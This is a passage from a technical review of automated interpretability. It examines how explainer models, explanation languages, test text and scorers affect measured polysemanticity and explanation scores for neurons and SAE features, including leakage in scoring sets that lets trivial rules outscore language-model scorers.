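Gemma's SAE features had the most similar labels of any units in the study, which would make them the most monosemantic, yet their labels scored near chance. Kopf and colleagues take the low scores as support for recent doubts about whether SAEs improve interpretability, although Paulo and colleagues had found that features score higher than neurons. The test may be partly responsible for the low scores, because it averages a unit's activation over a text of up to 512 tokens, which could obscure a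 feature that fires on only one or two of them.

PRISM features a neuron in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL that OpenAI had listed as "possibly monosemantic". The method returned labels for quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles, among others. These labels may correct OpenAI's listing, but PRISM always makes five clusters, and it groups excerpts by what the whole excerpt is about. A neuron that fires on numbers would have excerpts about cooking, sport and finance, and the labels may reflect those differences. Numbers and the word "a" both indicate how many of something there are, so two of the labels could describe parts of one pattern.

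In a small check against human judgement, one of the paper's authors labelled the clusters for six units without seeing the model's labels. The author's polysemanticity ratings correlated highly with the automatic score. However, the author and the model saw the same clusters, so the check provides little evidence about whether the clustering was right.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, let the number of concepts vary. OpenAI's GPT-4o drafts broad descriptions of a neuron and splits them into single conditions, then a clustering step merges those with nearly the same meaning. The last stage rewrites each cluster's representative up to five times, with eight candidates per round, and keeps the one that lets a simulator best predict the neuron's activity. The study covered 200 frequently active neurons in each of four layers of three models. It found about five concepts per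 neuron in Llama 3.1 8B and between two and three in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B.

The rewriting raised the average correlation by 0.05 to 0.10, for example from 0.45 to 0.51 in layer 5 of Llama and from 0.45 to 0.55 in layer 25 of Gemma. The baseline in these figures is Liu and colleagues' own system without the rewriting stage, although they present the gain as an improvement on single-pass explanation. Both versions have the same number of concepts per neuron, so the gain comes from better wording rather than longer lists, and it is evidence about the explainer more than about polysemanticity. Part of the gain may also come from selection, because the rewriting stage picks candidates by the same score that the paper reports.

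The published examples also raise doubts about the counts, because a list of descriptions can evidently both repeat an idea and leave others out. One Llama neuron has three descriptions that express the same idea at three levels of generality: the token "Rolla", which is a town in Missouri; towns known for a particular institution; and the names of any towns. For another neuron, the first drafts mentioned words such as "calculate" and "compute", but none of the six final descriptions does.

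### Whether a complete list is an explanation

If a method did produce a complete and accurate list of the unit's concepts, the unit would count as interpretable by the standard of Puri and colleagues. There is a good case for this, because someone who reads "days of the week and names of chess openings" can predict the unit's behavior perfectly, and the score measures prediction. The lack of any relation between the concepts may be a flaw in the unit's design, but it doesn't prevent people from understanding the unit.

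The usual reply is that a long enough list of concepts fits any unit, as La Rosa and Gilpin observed of logical formulas. *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units* (Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco, 2021) adds that the usual score does not correct for this. A search allowed up to three concepts can still return just one, so its best overlap with the unit's activity can only stay the same or rise. In one image network, formulas with up to three concepts scored higher than single concepts for 99.8 per cent of units.

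Makinwa and colleagues propose a different measure, detection accuracy, which is the share of pictures containing what the explanation describes in which the unit responds to it. On this measure, single concepts did better for 56 per cent of the units and longer formulas for 43 per cent. The measure is a form of precision and does not penalise length itself. If a unit responds equally reliably to two unrelated concepts, naming both does not lower the score. A longer formula loses only when it adds something that the unit detects less consistently. This makes the measure useful against padding, but it also ignores whatever the explanation leaves out. When the team used it to choose among the candidate formulas, 438 of 512 units ended up with a single concept.

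Counting bits penalizes length directly. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an explanation as a message and prefer the shortest one that conveys the activity accurately enough. *Evaluating Explanations* also uses bits to measure how concise an SAE explanation is. The idea applies to lists of concepts too. In an invented example, a unit activates on a concept that occurs once per thousand tokens in a sample of a million. Without the concept, stating which tokens activate the unit takes about 11,400 bits. The phrase "names of chess openings" takes about 64 bits, at 16 bits a word, and a reader who knows the concept can find those tokens unaided. If a passage occurs only once, pointing to its token among the million takes 20 bits, fewer than quoting four words to identify it.

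When a list's length is counted in bits, a list of ten recurring concepts saves many times more bits than it uses, while a list of individual passages never saves more than it uses. The objection that a list can fit anything is therefore sound when length isn't counted, but it gives no reason to reject a list of real concepts. Counting bits does not measure whether a person can use the explanation. A list of forty concepts might save thousands of bits and still be more than anyone can keep in mind.

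A different objection is that the neuron is the wrong thing to explain. Even a perfect list of a neuron's concepts only lets a reader predict the activation from the text, not identify the concept from the activation. If a neuron responds to ten equally frequent concepts, knowing that it fired leaves open which one is present, and finding out takes another $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3, bits of information from elsewhere in the network. Ayonrinde and colleagues argue that interpretable parts must make sense one at a time, so that understanding several together amounts to understanding each separately. If the model stores its concepts as directions across many neurons, those directions meet this requirement better than the neurons do.

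This is a strong reason to prefer SAE features, but it does not remove the problem of length. Complexity can move from the descriptions into the number of units. An SAE with enough features could devote one to every passage in its training data, and each would have a perfect explanation. Ayonrinde and colleagues make this precise by bounding the cost of describing one token's activity:

$$\text{bits} \lesssim L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

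Here $D$ is the number of features in the SAE, $L_0$ is how many are active at once, and $B$ is the number of bits used for each activation. An SAE on GPT-2 Small with 25,000 features and 65 active, at 7 bits each, takes 1,405 bits. Sending the layer's 768 values directly takes 5,376 bits. With a separate feature for every possible text of 128 tokens, only one feature is active at a time, but identifying it takes about 2,000 bits. (The paper prints 13,993, apparently because it multiplied the two terms in the bracket instead of adding them.) The 25,000-feature SAE needs the fewest bits of the three, although the comparison favours it slightly because it reproduces the activity only approximately.

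A test on handwritten digits gave the same ordering. Among SAEs of equal accuracy, the one with the shortest description had features that looked like pen strokes. The sparsest SAEs learned features close to whole digits from the dataset, and the densest learned small fragments. Whole digits would be the easiest to label, but they are the least useful for explaining how digits are built. Changing the unit therefore helps only if the length penalty counts the number of units as well as the words that describe them.

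### How the language changes the verdict

Whether a unit counts as polysemantic can depend on which words the explainer may use. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, introduced the method of explaining neurons with logical formulas over labelled concepts. For one neuron in their image network, the best single label was "bullring", with an overlap (IoU) of 0.05. A formula of ten concepts reached 0.17 by listing bullrings, pitches, tennis courts, baseball fields and several other places, and excluding football fields and railings. An explainer limited to single labels would describe this neuron as a poor bullring detector. One limited to formulas would list eight places and two exceptions, and one using English could say that the neuron detects sports grounds other than football fields.

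The paper reports a manual inspection of 128 neurons with formulas of this length. Of these, 40 (31 per cent) were judged to respond to at least some unrelated concepts, and the other 88 to have a coherent meaning. But for 28 of those 88, the words in the formula had no obvious connection. For example, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" describes a neuron that detects vertical rails, for which the dataset has no label. A reader who had only the formulas and not the pictures would have counted those 28 as polysemantic too, which would raise the share to 53 per cent.

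Sometimes people also lack a word for what a unit represents. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, defines a concept as information that a network treats as the same across contexts, whether or not people have a name for it. A unit could represent one such unnamed concept, and any explainer would still have to describe it by listing familiar fragments. The list would then be needed only because the language lacks a word, and a longer list would improve the prediction without revealing what the items share.

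The source of the labels matters as well as their number. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) compares four ways of marking concepts in images, including annotation by people and by different models. For one range of activations, the average IoU of the resulting explanations ranged from 0.107 to 0.187, while detection accuracy stayed between 0.374 and 0.384. An IoU cut-off would therefore pass different numbers of units depending on the source of the labels.

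Some units remain poorly explained even when the explanation is longer. Across all the neurons that Mu and Andreas explained, the average IoU rose by 68 per cent, from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with ten, and then levelled off, leaving most of the mismatch in place. A higher score also does not always make a neuron easier to understand. In a second network, which classifies whether one sentence follows from another, a five-part formula scored 0.586 for one neuron. It required a noun in the first sentence and the absence of "sleeping", "alone" and "nobody" from the second. Mu and Andreas labelled that neuron "unclear", yet they could recognise another neuron as sensitive to gender although its explanation scored only 0.123.

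*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) introduces a language for describing language-model features that falls between formulas and English. A description can match an exact string, all forms of a word, or a category such as colours. It can also restrict a match to a context, put matches in sequence, or join alternatives with "or". On SAE features of GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, these descriptions scored about as well as English ones. Their median length was 41 characters, compared with 55 and 139 for the two English methods. Using the restricted language therefore reduced accuracy only slightly, if at all, on these mostly simple features.

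The description language of Boggust and colleagues is useful here mainly because each alternative is a separate component that can be counted, whereas an English explainer can cover several concepts with one vague phrase. They found that the average number of components rises from the early layers to the later ones. Some of that increase reflects features with a single intricate meaning, and some reflects features with several meanings, so the number of alternatives is a better sign of polysemanticity than the total number of components. The explainer described one feature as clothing or the name Ernest. For more entangled features it produced long strings of unrelated tokens, and Boggust and colleagues state that their language is "not a solution to polysemanticity".

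The clothing-or-Ernest feature fails if the rules permit one category and succeeds if they permit two. Both verdicts are correct, because the attainable score is defined only for a given explanation language and length. Reporting how the score rises as more concepts are permitted would be more informative. The score of a unit with ten equal concepts would rise from 0.32 to 1, whereas that of the noisy unit described earlier would stay at 0.71 however many phrases the explainer added.

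## How much of a low score comes from the explainer

Researchers can test the premise that the explainer would have found a good explanation by keeping the unit, the scorer and the scoring set fixed and changing only the explanation. Suppose a new explanation $E'$ is better than the old one, $E$. Since no permitted explanation can beat the attainable score $A(u)$,

$$A(u) - Q(u,E) \;\ge\; Q(u,E') - Q(u,E)$$

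The explanation gap, the amount by which the old explanation fell short, is therefore at least as large as the gain. Measured scores give a fair estimate of the gain only if the scorer is equally accurate with both explanations and the gain persists on new text.

The test also needs a scorer that responds to the explanation. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* checked this on 49 SAE features of GPT-2 Small, using text without the clues that had inflated fuzzing scores. The correlation averaged 0.33 with the real explanations and 0.01 with shuffled ones.

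### Variation between explanations of one unit

The same explainer can describe one neuron well or badly depending on how the prompt presents the excerpts. Lee and colleagues showed GPT-4 the activity of a GPT-2 XL neuron in five formats. With four of them, GPT-4 gave some version of "words ending in 'amy'", which the team rated 4.2 to 4.6 out of 5. With the other, it gave "adjectives related to texture", which they rated 2.6, perhaps because the excerpts contained words like "creamy".

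Repeated sampling can produce even larger differences. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), from the research lab Transluce, sampled several descriptions of each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The five published for one neuron scored 0.04, 0.28, 0.86, 0.01 and 0.08. The best listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", while the worst mentioned "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation". Anyone who had sampled only the worst might have concluded that the neuron had no pattern. This is one illustrative example, so it does not show how often a single attempt goes that wrong.

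*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* gives a better idea of how often this happens. In the study, Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini explained the same features, and Gemini Flash scored all the explanations. The study then calculated an intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. It would be 1 if changing the explainer made no difference. For simulation scores it was 0.57 in Pythia-160M and 0.44 in Apertus-8B, so about half of the variation arose within features when the explainer changed. Paraphrasing the explanations gave much higher values, 0.86 and 0.93, so most of the effect came from the content of the explanations rather than their wording.

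Detection scores depended less on the explainer, with values of 0.75 and 0.85. Fuzzing scores were unstable even under paraphrase, at 0.24 and 0.27, so fuzzing is a poor way to tell whether a new explanation of a single feature is better than the old one.

### The early comparisons on GPT-2 XL

Bills and colleagues hired contractors whose explanations outscored GPT-4's. Atkinson and Feucht note that scores rose only slowly as the explainer model grew. Scores also rose when GPT-4 revised its explanations. It proposed possible counterexamples, the team recorded the neuron's activations on them, and GPT-4 rewrote the explanation accordingly. The team had noticed early on that explanations were too broad, and revision addresses this problem. Top excerpts show where a neuron fires but give little information about similar text on which it does not fire.

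Real neurons have no known correct explanation, so the OpenAI team also made 19 "neuron puzzles", artificial activation patterns whose explanation is known. Lee and colleagues later used a text-embedding model to measure how similar GPT-4's answers were to the correct ones. The average similarity was 0.856 with OpenAI's prompt and 0.866 with a simpler one. These averages don't measure how many puzzles GPT-4 solved.

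Singh, Hsu and colleagues tested how often an explainer recovers a known answer. Their method, SASC, has a language model describe the phrases to which a unit responds most. They ran it on artificial units, each of which responded to text according to its similarity to a chosen key phrase. According to Atkinson and Feucht's summary, SASC recovered 88 per cent of the key phrases, but only 67 per cent when the researchers restricted the text or added a lot of noise.

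We can put these rates into the earlier calculation, in which 500 of 1,000 units have a good short description. If the explainer misses 12 per cent of those, 560 units score low, and 89 per cent of them lack a good short description. If it misses 33 per cent, 75 per cent of the low-scoring units lack one. Real units are probably harder to explain, because each artificial one had a single concept with a ready-made name. Atkinson and Feucht also suspect that the choice of reference text inflated the results.

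The most direct evidence for GPT-2 XL comes from the experiment in which Lee and colleagues obtained the average of 0.12 mentioned earlier. They also tried GPT-3.5 as the explainer and four new prompts, with the same scorer throughout. Their "Summary" prompt replaced OpenAI's list of tokens and activations with the plain excerpt, followed by its strongly activating tokens.

| Explainer | OpenAI's prompt | Summary prompt |
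|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.096 | 0.125 |
| GPT-4 | 0.121 | 0.124 |

With GPT-3.5, the new prompt raised the average score by 0.03, so the old explanations accounted for part of the low scores. With GPT-4, all five formats scored between 0.119 and 0.124, and the differences were not statistically significant.

The human ratings may explain why better prompts stopped helping. Five of the paper's authors rated GPT-4's explanations at about 4.4 out of 5 for neurons that had scored above 0.35 in OpenAI's data. On neurons chosen by the same rule, GPT-4's explanations averaged a simulation score of only 0.23. The raters judged the explanations against strongly activating text, which the explainer had also read. Since the explanations already fitted that text well, improving the fit could not have raised the score much. The rest of the shortfall would have to come from the neuron's behaviour on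 other text, its irregularity, or the scorer.

### Selecting the best of many explanations

Choi and colleagues used the variation between samples by having their explainer, GPT-4o mini, read 10 to 20 top excerpts and write $k$ descriptions of a neuron from varied prompts. A scorer then selected the description that best predicted the neuron's activity on separate validation text. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on the selected descriptions for 2,000 neurons and drew 25 descriptions per neuron from the tuned explainer.

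The team compared the system with a human expert on 100 random neurons. The expert, one of the paper's authors, was the most successful of four. The expert read the same pool of excerpts and could check descriptions against the scorer and improve them, making about three attempts per neuron. The team picked each side's best description on the validation text and scored it on a third set. The automated descriptions averaged 0.61 and the human ones 0.55, and the automated description scored higher for 75 of the 100 neurons.

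This scorer may have favoured the automated descriptions, because the team had trained it on descriptions by a similar explainer. With an ordinary prompted scorer, the automated descriptions averaged 0.38 and the human ones 0.34, and the automated ones scored higher for 65 neurons. So the automated system's advantage is probably real but small. This result is the opposite of OpenAI's finding that people write better explanations than the model, although the automated system had many more attempts.

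Choosing the highest-scoring of several explanations raises the measured score even when the chosen explanation is no better than the others. Suppose ten explanations are equally good, and each measured score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the ten scores will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the true score, or about 0.15 too high.

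If the explanations also differ in real quality, part of the winner's lead is genuine. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of their quality, $\sigma$ that of the error, and $m_k$ the expected maximum of $k$ standard normal draws. The winner's average lead over a typical candidate is $m_k\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}$, and the part due to error is

$$\text{inflation} = m_k\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}}$$

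With ten candidates and $\sigma = \tau = 0.1$, the winner appears to gain 0.22, of which 0.11 is real. Scoring the winner again on text not used to select it removes the other 0.11.

Choi and colleagues checked this for 100 neurons. The best of 25 descriptions scored on average 0.04 lower on the test text than on the validation text, so selection had inflated the scores slightly. Selection could also account for much of the 0.05 to 0.10 that Liu and colleagues gained by rewriting. If the 40 candidates their system could generate for each concept were equally good, a scoring error of 0.03 would inflate the winner's score by 0.065.

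Choosing units by their scores introduces a similar bias. Lee and colleagues found that OpenAI's prompt did slightly better than the others for GPT-4 on neurons that had scored well in OpenAI's data, but not on random neurons. OpenAI had obtained those scores with the same explainer and prompt, so the selection favoured neurons on which that combination had scored well by chance. Conversely, a team that re-explains only its lowest-scoring units will tend to see higher scores even if the new explanations are no better, because some of the old scores were low by chance. The team can avoid this by scoring the old and new explanations on the same fresh text.

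The average score of the best of $k$ descriptions followed a smooth curve towards a limit as $k$ grew. A curve fitted to $k \le 25$ correctly predicted the scores up to $k = 50$. The limit rose when Choi and colleagues tuned the explainer on its own best descriptions, and rose again, by less, when they trained a Llama model on descriptions from the tuned explainer. The kind of neuron and the scoring method had not changed, so the original limit was due to the explainer and was not the highest average score attainable for the neurons. Taking more samples from one model gives a better choice among the descriptions it tends to write, but may still miss one that it rarely writes.

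### Explainers with more than top excerpts

An explainer that can run tests can collect evidence that the excerpts lack. *SAGE* (Han, Xu et al., 2025) describes a system in which GPT-5 proposes several explanations of an SAE feature and writes a sentence to test each one. The system runs each sentence through the model being explained and records the feature's activation. GPT-5 then accepts, rejects or refines the explanation, or tries another test. The baseline, Neuronpedia's standard single-pass method, also used GPT-5 and the same top excerpts, so the comparison isolates the effect of testing.

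For one feature of Qwen3 4B, the single-pass explanation was English negative contractions with "n't". Tests showed that the feature did not activate on "won't" or "don't", and the final explanation covered only "can't". GPT-5 wrote both explanations, so the first was probably too broad because GPT-5 lacked evidence rather than ability.

The study used 120 features, ten from each of four layers in three models. Averaged over these layers, the correlation between simulated and real activations rose from 0.64 to 0.71. Generative accuracy rose much more, from 0.30 to 0.59. This is the share of sentences, written by a language model from the explanation alone, that activate the feature to more than half of its maximum in the top excerpts.

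The larger gain, on the generative test, is harder to interpret because the system refines its explanations by writing sentences and checking their activations, which is almost the same task as the test. The test also does not penalise an explanation for being too narrow, so "can't" would get full marks even if the feature had ten other triggers. The 0.07 increase in correlation is better evidence that the earlier explanations had lowered the scores discussed so far, though with ten features per layer it is only a rough estimate.

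Atkinson and Feucht describe a similar system for image models called MAIA, in which GPT-4V generates and edits pictures to test hypotheses about a neuron. For artificial neurons with known labels, human judges clearly preferred MAIA's explanations to those of a single-step method and slightly preferred them to explanations written by humans.

Another source of evidence is a unit's effect on the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) tests two ways of measuring it. Vocabulary projection multiplies the unit's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final vector into scores for the next token. This shows which tokens the unit promotes or suppresses and doesn't require running any text. Token change amplifies the unit while the model reads random text, then lists the tokens whose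 scores change most. In both cases, GPT-4o mini wrote a description from the resulting token lists.

To test how well each description identified text that activates the unit, the team had Gemini write five sentences that should activate it and five that should not. The description passed if average activation was higher on the first five. For neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 86 per cent of the ordinary descriptions passed, against 71 per cent for vocabulary projection and 74 per cent for token change. Output evidence is therefore a poor substitute for top excerpts when the aim is to predict activity.

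Output evidence is more useful when added to excerpts. For SAE features of Gemma 2, combining the two improved on the best single method by 6 to 10 per cent, both on this test and on one in which judges had to recognise the unit's effect. One feature in the paper fires on text about competition in business and finance, and it promotes words related to war. Together, these facts suggest expressions such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone. The descriptions also helped the team find text that activates some "dead" features, which previously had no recorded activations.

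The same experiment independently checks best-of-$k$ selection. The descriptions by Choi and colleagues passed the sentence test for 90 per cent of the Llama neurons, four percentage points more than the ordinary descriptions. Since Gemini wrote new sentences for this test, the gain cannot come from overfitting to the excerpts used for selection.

### Newer models on the same features

Many published explanations of SAE features come from GPT-4o mini, which wrote Neuronpedia's default descriptions. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared these with explanations by GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an explainer they trained. GPT-5.4 mini evaluated the explanations from all four. The table gives generative accuracy in per cent for two layers of each explained model.

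| Explained model | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Trained explainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, first layer tested | 21.0 | 38.9 | 40.0 | 46.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B, second layer tested | 27.8 | 49.3 | 49.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, first layer tested | 33.9 | 54.5 | 55.7 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, second layer tested | 27.9 | 46.7 | 49.7 | 52.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B, first layer tested | 37.6 | 35.3 | 44.4 | 53.6 |
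| Gemma 2 27B, second layer tested | 16.2 | 18.6 | 18.8 | 26.6 |

In the two smaller models, replacing GPT-4o mini with either stronger explainer added 18 to 22 percentage points, so a large part of the poor performance there came from GPT-4o mini's explanations. In Gemma 2 27B, the stronger explainers helped much less, and in one layer GPT-5 did slightly worse than GPT-4o mini.

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 come from different companies, yet in the smaller models their results differ by at most three points. The trained explainer did better in all six layers, so their agreement doesn't reflect a limit set by the features. Instead of showing the trained explainer excerpts, the researchers add the feature's direction to its internal activations. They trained it first to imitate Neuronpedia's descriptions, then to prefer descriptions from which a language model could write text that strongly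 activates the feature.

That training closely resembles the generative test, so the explainer's lead may partly reflect practice. On the sentence test of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, the explainer was nearly level with GPT-5 in the first layer of Gemma 2 9B and two points behind in the second. Still, some of its corrections are convincing. Neuronpedia described one Gemma feature as code syntax related to web development or programming instructions, but a text written from that description did not activate the feature at all. The trained explainer described the feature as the programming language Dart, and a text about Dart activated it more strongly than any of its recorded top excerpts.

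### Why a plateau is weaker evidence than a gain

Changing the explainer raised the average correlation score modestly, by 0.03 or less for the random GPT-2 XL neurons and by 0.07 for the SAE features that Han and colleagues tested. Even the better explanations fell short of a perfect score by 0.88 for the neurons and 0.29 for the features. The remaining gap is not necessarily due to the units.

The comparison with a human expert gives some support for this. Choi and colleagues found that human and automated scores were correlated across neurons, so the neurons that were hard for the expert tended to be hard for the model too. Low attainable scores would produce this pattern. But both explainers read the same kind of top excerpts, and the same scorer graded them. If the excerpts for a neuron show only one of its concepts, neither explainer can name the others. If the scorer handles a certain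 kind of explanation badly, both scores will be lower.

A search can also stop improving because of its design. In a sample of 20 Llama neurons, Liu and colleagues saw scores level off after about five rounds of rewriting, and concluded that five rounds were enough. Their published prompt for this stage contains earlier explanations and their scores, but no excerpts. The explainer is told to refine the best explanation so far, so it is unlikely to produce a completely different idea. Han and colleagues found a similar levelling off when they varied the number of initial explanations. Increasing the number from 5 to 15 raised the correlation only from 0.648 to 0.667, and they observed that the extra explanations often repeated existing ones.

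Sometimes an explanation improves but its score does not. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) created 80 artificial features, each with a strong, a medium and a zero level of activation. For each feature, it compared a correct explanation with one that swapped the strong and medium cases. A method called DAME scored the correct explanation higher for all 80 features, and a method that predicts activation in discrete steps did so for 67. Methods based on yes-or-no judgements, including fuzzing-style ones, did so for at most 22. A team using one of these yes-or-no methods could correct a mistake about how strongly a feature responds, see no gain in the score, and wrongly conclude that the feature could not be explained any better.

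## How much of a low score comes from the scorer and the test examples

When a better explanation fails to raise a score, the test may be at fault. A low score is evidence of a poor explanation only if a good one would have scored well, which depends on the test's reliability and validity. A test is reliable if repeating it gives the same unit about the same score, and valid if the score measures how well the explanation describes the unit. A rule that gave every unit 0.1 would be reliable but invalid. Poor reliability raises or lowers individual scores unpredictably, but averaging over repeated tests reduces the error. Repeating the test would not reveal poor validity, which can shift thousands of scores in the same direction.

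### Repeating the test on new text

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, the source of the earlier figures on changing the explainer, also varied the text. It covered about 250 SAE features at a time from Pythia-160M and from Apertus-8B, a multilingual model. In the corpus condition, the researchers explained and scored the same features on four collections: the Pile (the SAEs' training data), C4 (web text), Wikipedia, and code from GitHub. In the draw condition, they wrote and scored five explanations of each feature, each based on ten passages picked at random from the 100 that activated it most.

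Besides simulation, detection and fuzzing, the study used purity, a score from Puri and colleagues. The scorer rates how clearly each passage expresses the described concept, and purity is high if the passages that activate the feature most are also the ones that express it.

The study again measured reliability with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. The ICC is about 0 when features' scores differ no more than they would by chance. By convention, values below 0.5 are poor and values of 0.75 or more are good. Each cell below gives Pythia first and Apertus second.

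| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw of passages | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |

A true share of variance can't be negative, but its estimate falls below zero when the features' average scores are closer together than random scores would be. A feature's simulation score on one draw therefore gave almost no information about its score on the next.

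Each new draw of examples changed both the explanation and the test examples, but the test examples seem to have mattered more. For one Pythia feature, five draws produced almost identical explanations, yet the simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. The detection score was 0.65 every time.

The simulation result may overstate the problem in other pipelines. The paper describes simulation as a prediction for every token, but in its printed prompt the scorer is told to give one number per text. If each correlation is computed from only 20 texts, its standard error is about 0.23 when the true value is zero, which would account for much of the scatter. The average simulation score over all the Pythia features also varied, from −0.12 on one draw to 0.52 on another. With 239 features, independent sampling would have kept these averages within a few hundredths of each other, so something that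 affected all the features must have differed between draws. A rough calculation from the published means and standard deviations suggests that removing these common shifts would raise the ICC only to about 0.1.

The ICC can be low even when errors are small. On Pythia, detection scores typically moved by about 0.05 from draw to draw, so a feature that scored 0.6 would probably have stayed between 0.5 and 0.7. The features' scores were so close together that these small errors still changed their order. Simulation scores typically moved by about 0.36, enough to turn a 0.5 into about 0.1 and to change how many features pass a cut-off.

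Averaging over several draws helps if the errors are independent. With $n$ draws, the reliability of the average is

$$\text{ICC}_n = \frac{n \cdot \text{ICC}}{1 + (n-1)\,\text{ICC}}$$

Detection would need about 14 draws on Pythia and 40 on Apertus to reach a reliability of 0.75. For simulation, the estimates are too close to zero to calculate how many draws it would need.

The unreliability matters most to anyone selecting particular features. For simulation, detection and purity, the ten best features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as little as two random sets of ten from the 239 features would (0.4 features on average), or less. By contrast, paraphrasing the explanations on Apertus left about nine of the top ten in place for simulation and detection. Average scores can hide this instability. On Pythia, the mean detection score stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 across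 all five draws.

A feature for programming code should score differently on GitHub and Wikipedia, so a low ICC across corpora may partly reflect real specialisation. Specialisation explains disagreement between the Pile and C4 less well, since both are general collections, but there too the overlap between the top ten features for simulation was below chance.

The study also divided the variance in scores among the conditions it had changed, including the design of the SAE. For simulation, about half came from the draw (50 per cent on Pythia, 47 on Apertus) and most of the rest from the corpus (38 and 39 per cent). SAE design contributed 2 and 3 per cent. Its largest share was 15 per cent, for detection on Apertus, where the corpus contributed 46. (The paper's main text gives somewhat different percentages in the same order.)

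These shares leave out stable differences between features. The study could compare only whole sets of scores, because features of different SAEs do not correspond one to one. Individual features may still differ a great deal between designs. But if one paper reports a higher average score than another, different test text is at least as plausible a reason as a better SAE.

### Changing the scorer while keeping the explanations

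*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* better isolates the scorer's effect. The study used 400 GPT-2 XL neurons from OpenAI's release, kept GPT-4's explanations and the original excerpts, and changed only how the predictions were made.

| Source of the predictions | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, as published by OpenAI | 0.160 |
| Jev | 0.197 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.125 |
| Laya, 322 million parameters | 0.012 |
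| Laya, 421 million parameters | 0.000 |
| Rule that uses only the order of the excerpts | 0.227 |

Jev is a commercial model that chooses among stated answers instead of generating text, and the Laya models are open models of the same type. The Laya models failed so completely as scorers that, to someone using only them, the 400 explanations would have seemed worthless, although better scorers gave the same explanations scores of 0.160 to 0.197.

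Jev scored higher than GPT-4 on 256 of the 400 neurons, so GPT-4's scores were probably a little too low. The evidence is weaker than that count suggests, because Jev had no advantage when the study compared only the rank order of the activations (0.074 against 0.083 for GPT-4). Jev's training data are also undisclosed and might include OpenAI's release, which has been public since 2023.

Most of Jev's lead also came from judging which excerpts were active rather than which tokens. The study separates the two by splitting the correlation:

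$$r = \sqrt{(1-u)(1-v)}\;r_{\text{within}} + \sqrt{uv}\;r_{\text{between}}$$

Here $u$ is the share of the real activity's variance that lies between excerpts, and $v$ is the same share for the predictions. The correlation $r_{\text{within}}$ compares tokens after subtracting each excerpt's average, and $r_{\text{between}}$ compares the averages themselves. Suppose a neuron fires on "verdict" and its explanation is "law". A scorer that predicts moderate activity on every word of a court report gets credit through the second term without identifying which words activate the neuron. The second term accounted for 0.027 of Jev's 0.037 lead.

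### Test sets that contain the answers

The rule at the bottom of the table predicts 1 for every token in a neuron's first five excerpts and 0 for all other tokens, without using the explanation or the text. Those five are the neuron's top-activating excerpts, which OpenAI's files list before the random ones. The rule scored higher than GPT-4 on 287 of the 400 neurons.

A simple case shows why such a crude rule does so well. If a neuron is either on or off, fires only in the top half of the excerpts, and is on for a fraction $p$ of all tokens, the rule scores

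$$r = \sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

If a neuron fires once in each of five top excerpts of 64 tokens, $p = 5/640$ and the rule scores only 0.09. To score 0.227, the rule would need about six firings per top excerpt. It therefore scores higher on neurons that stay active over much of a passage.

The result means that a correlation of 0.2 on this kind of scoring set does not by itself demonstrate any knowledge of what the neuron responds to. It is not evidence that GPT-4 cheated, because GPT-4 never saw the order of the excerpts. The study also chose this rule after seeing the data, which favours the rule.

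Fuzzing data on Neuronpedia contain stronger clues to which examples are positive. The study examined 1,001 stored runs on 500 random features of GPT-2 Small. Each positive example is a 17-token passage, cropped in 91 per cent of cases so that the strongest activation falls on the ninth token. Active tokens are marked, so the ninth token nearly always has a mark. For the negatives, the software restarts its random-number generator from the same seed each time, so the marks fall in the same few places, almost never on the ninth token.

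Answering "yes" whenever the ninth token has a mark gave a balanced accuracy of 0.979. The language-model scorers reached 0.838 on the same items, even though they had the explanations.

The figure of 0.979 depends on marks that the study rebuilt from the software, because Neuronpedia did not store the originals. The version and seed that Neuronpedia had used were also inferred. If the marks on the negatives fell at random positions instead, the rule would score 0.880 and beat the scorers on only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which is not statistically distinguishable from half.

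A rule that only counts the marks is more reliable because it does not depend on their positions. The software gives negatives 3.6 marks on average and positives 1.9, and the counting rule scored 0.969. In 27 newer runs on features of Gemma 2 2B, which used longer passages without centring, no equivalent of the ninth-token trick worked (0.552), but counting marks still scored 0.981, compared with 0.794 for the scorers. In EleutherAI's current software, the clue is instead that every negative has a mark at one fixed position.

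The study also derives how well any rule of this kind can do:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} \le \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + \text{TV})$$

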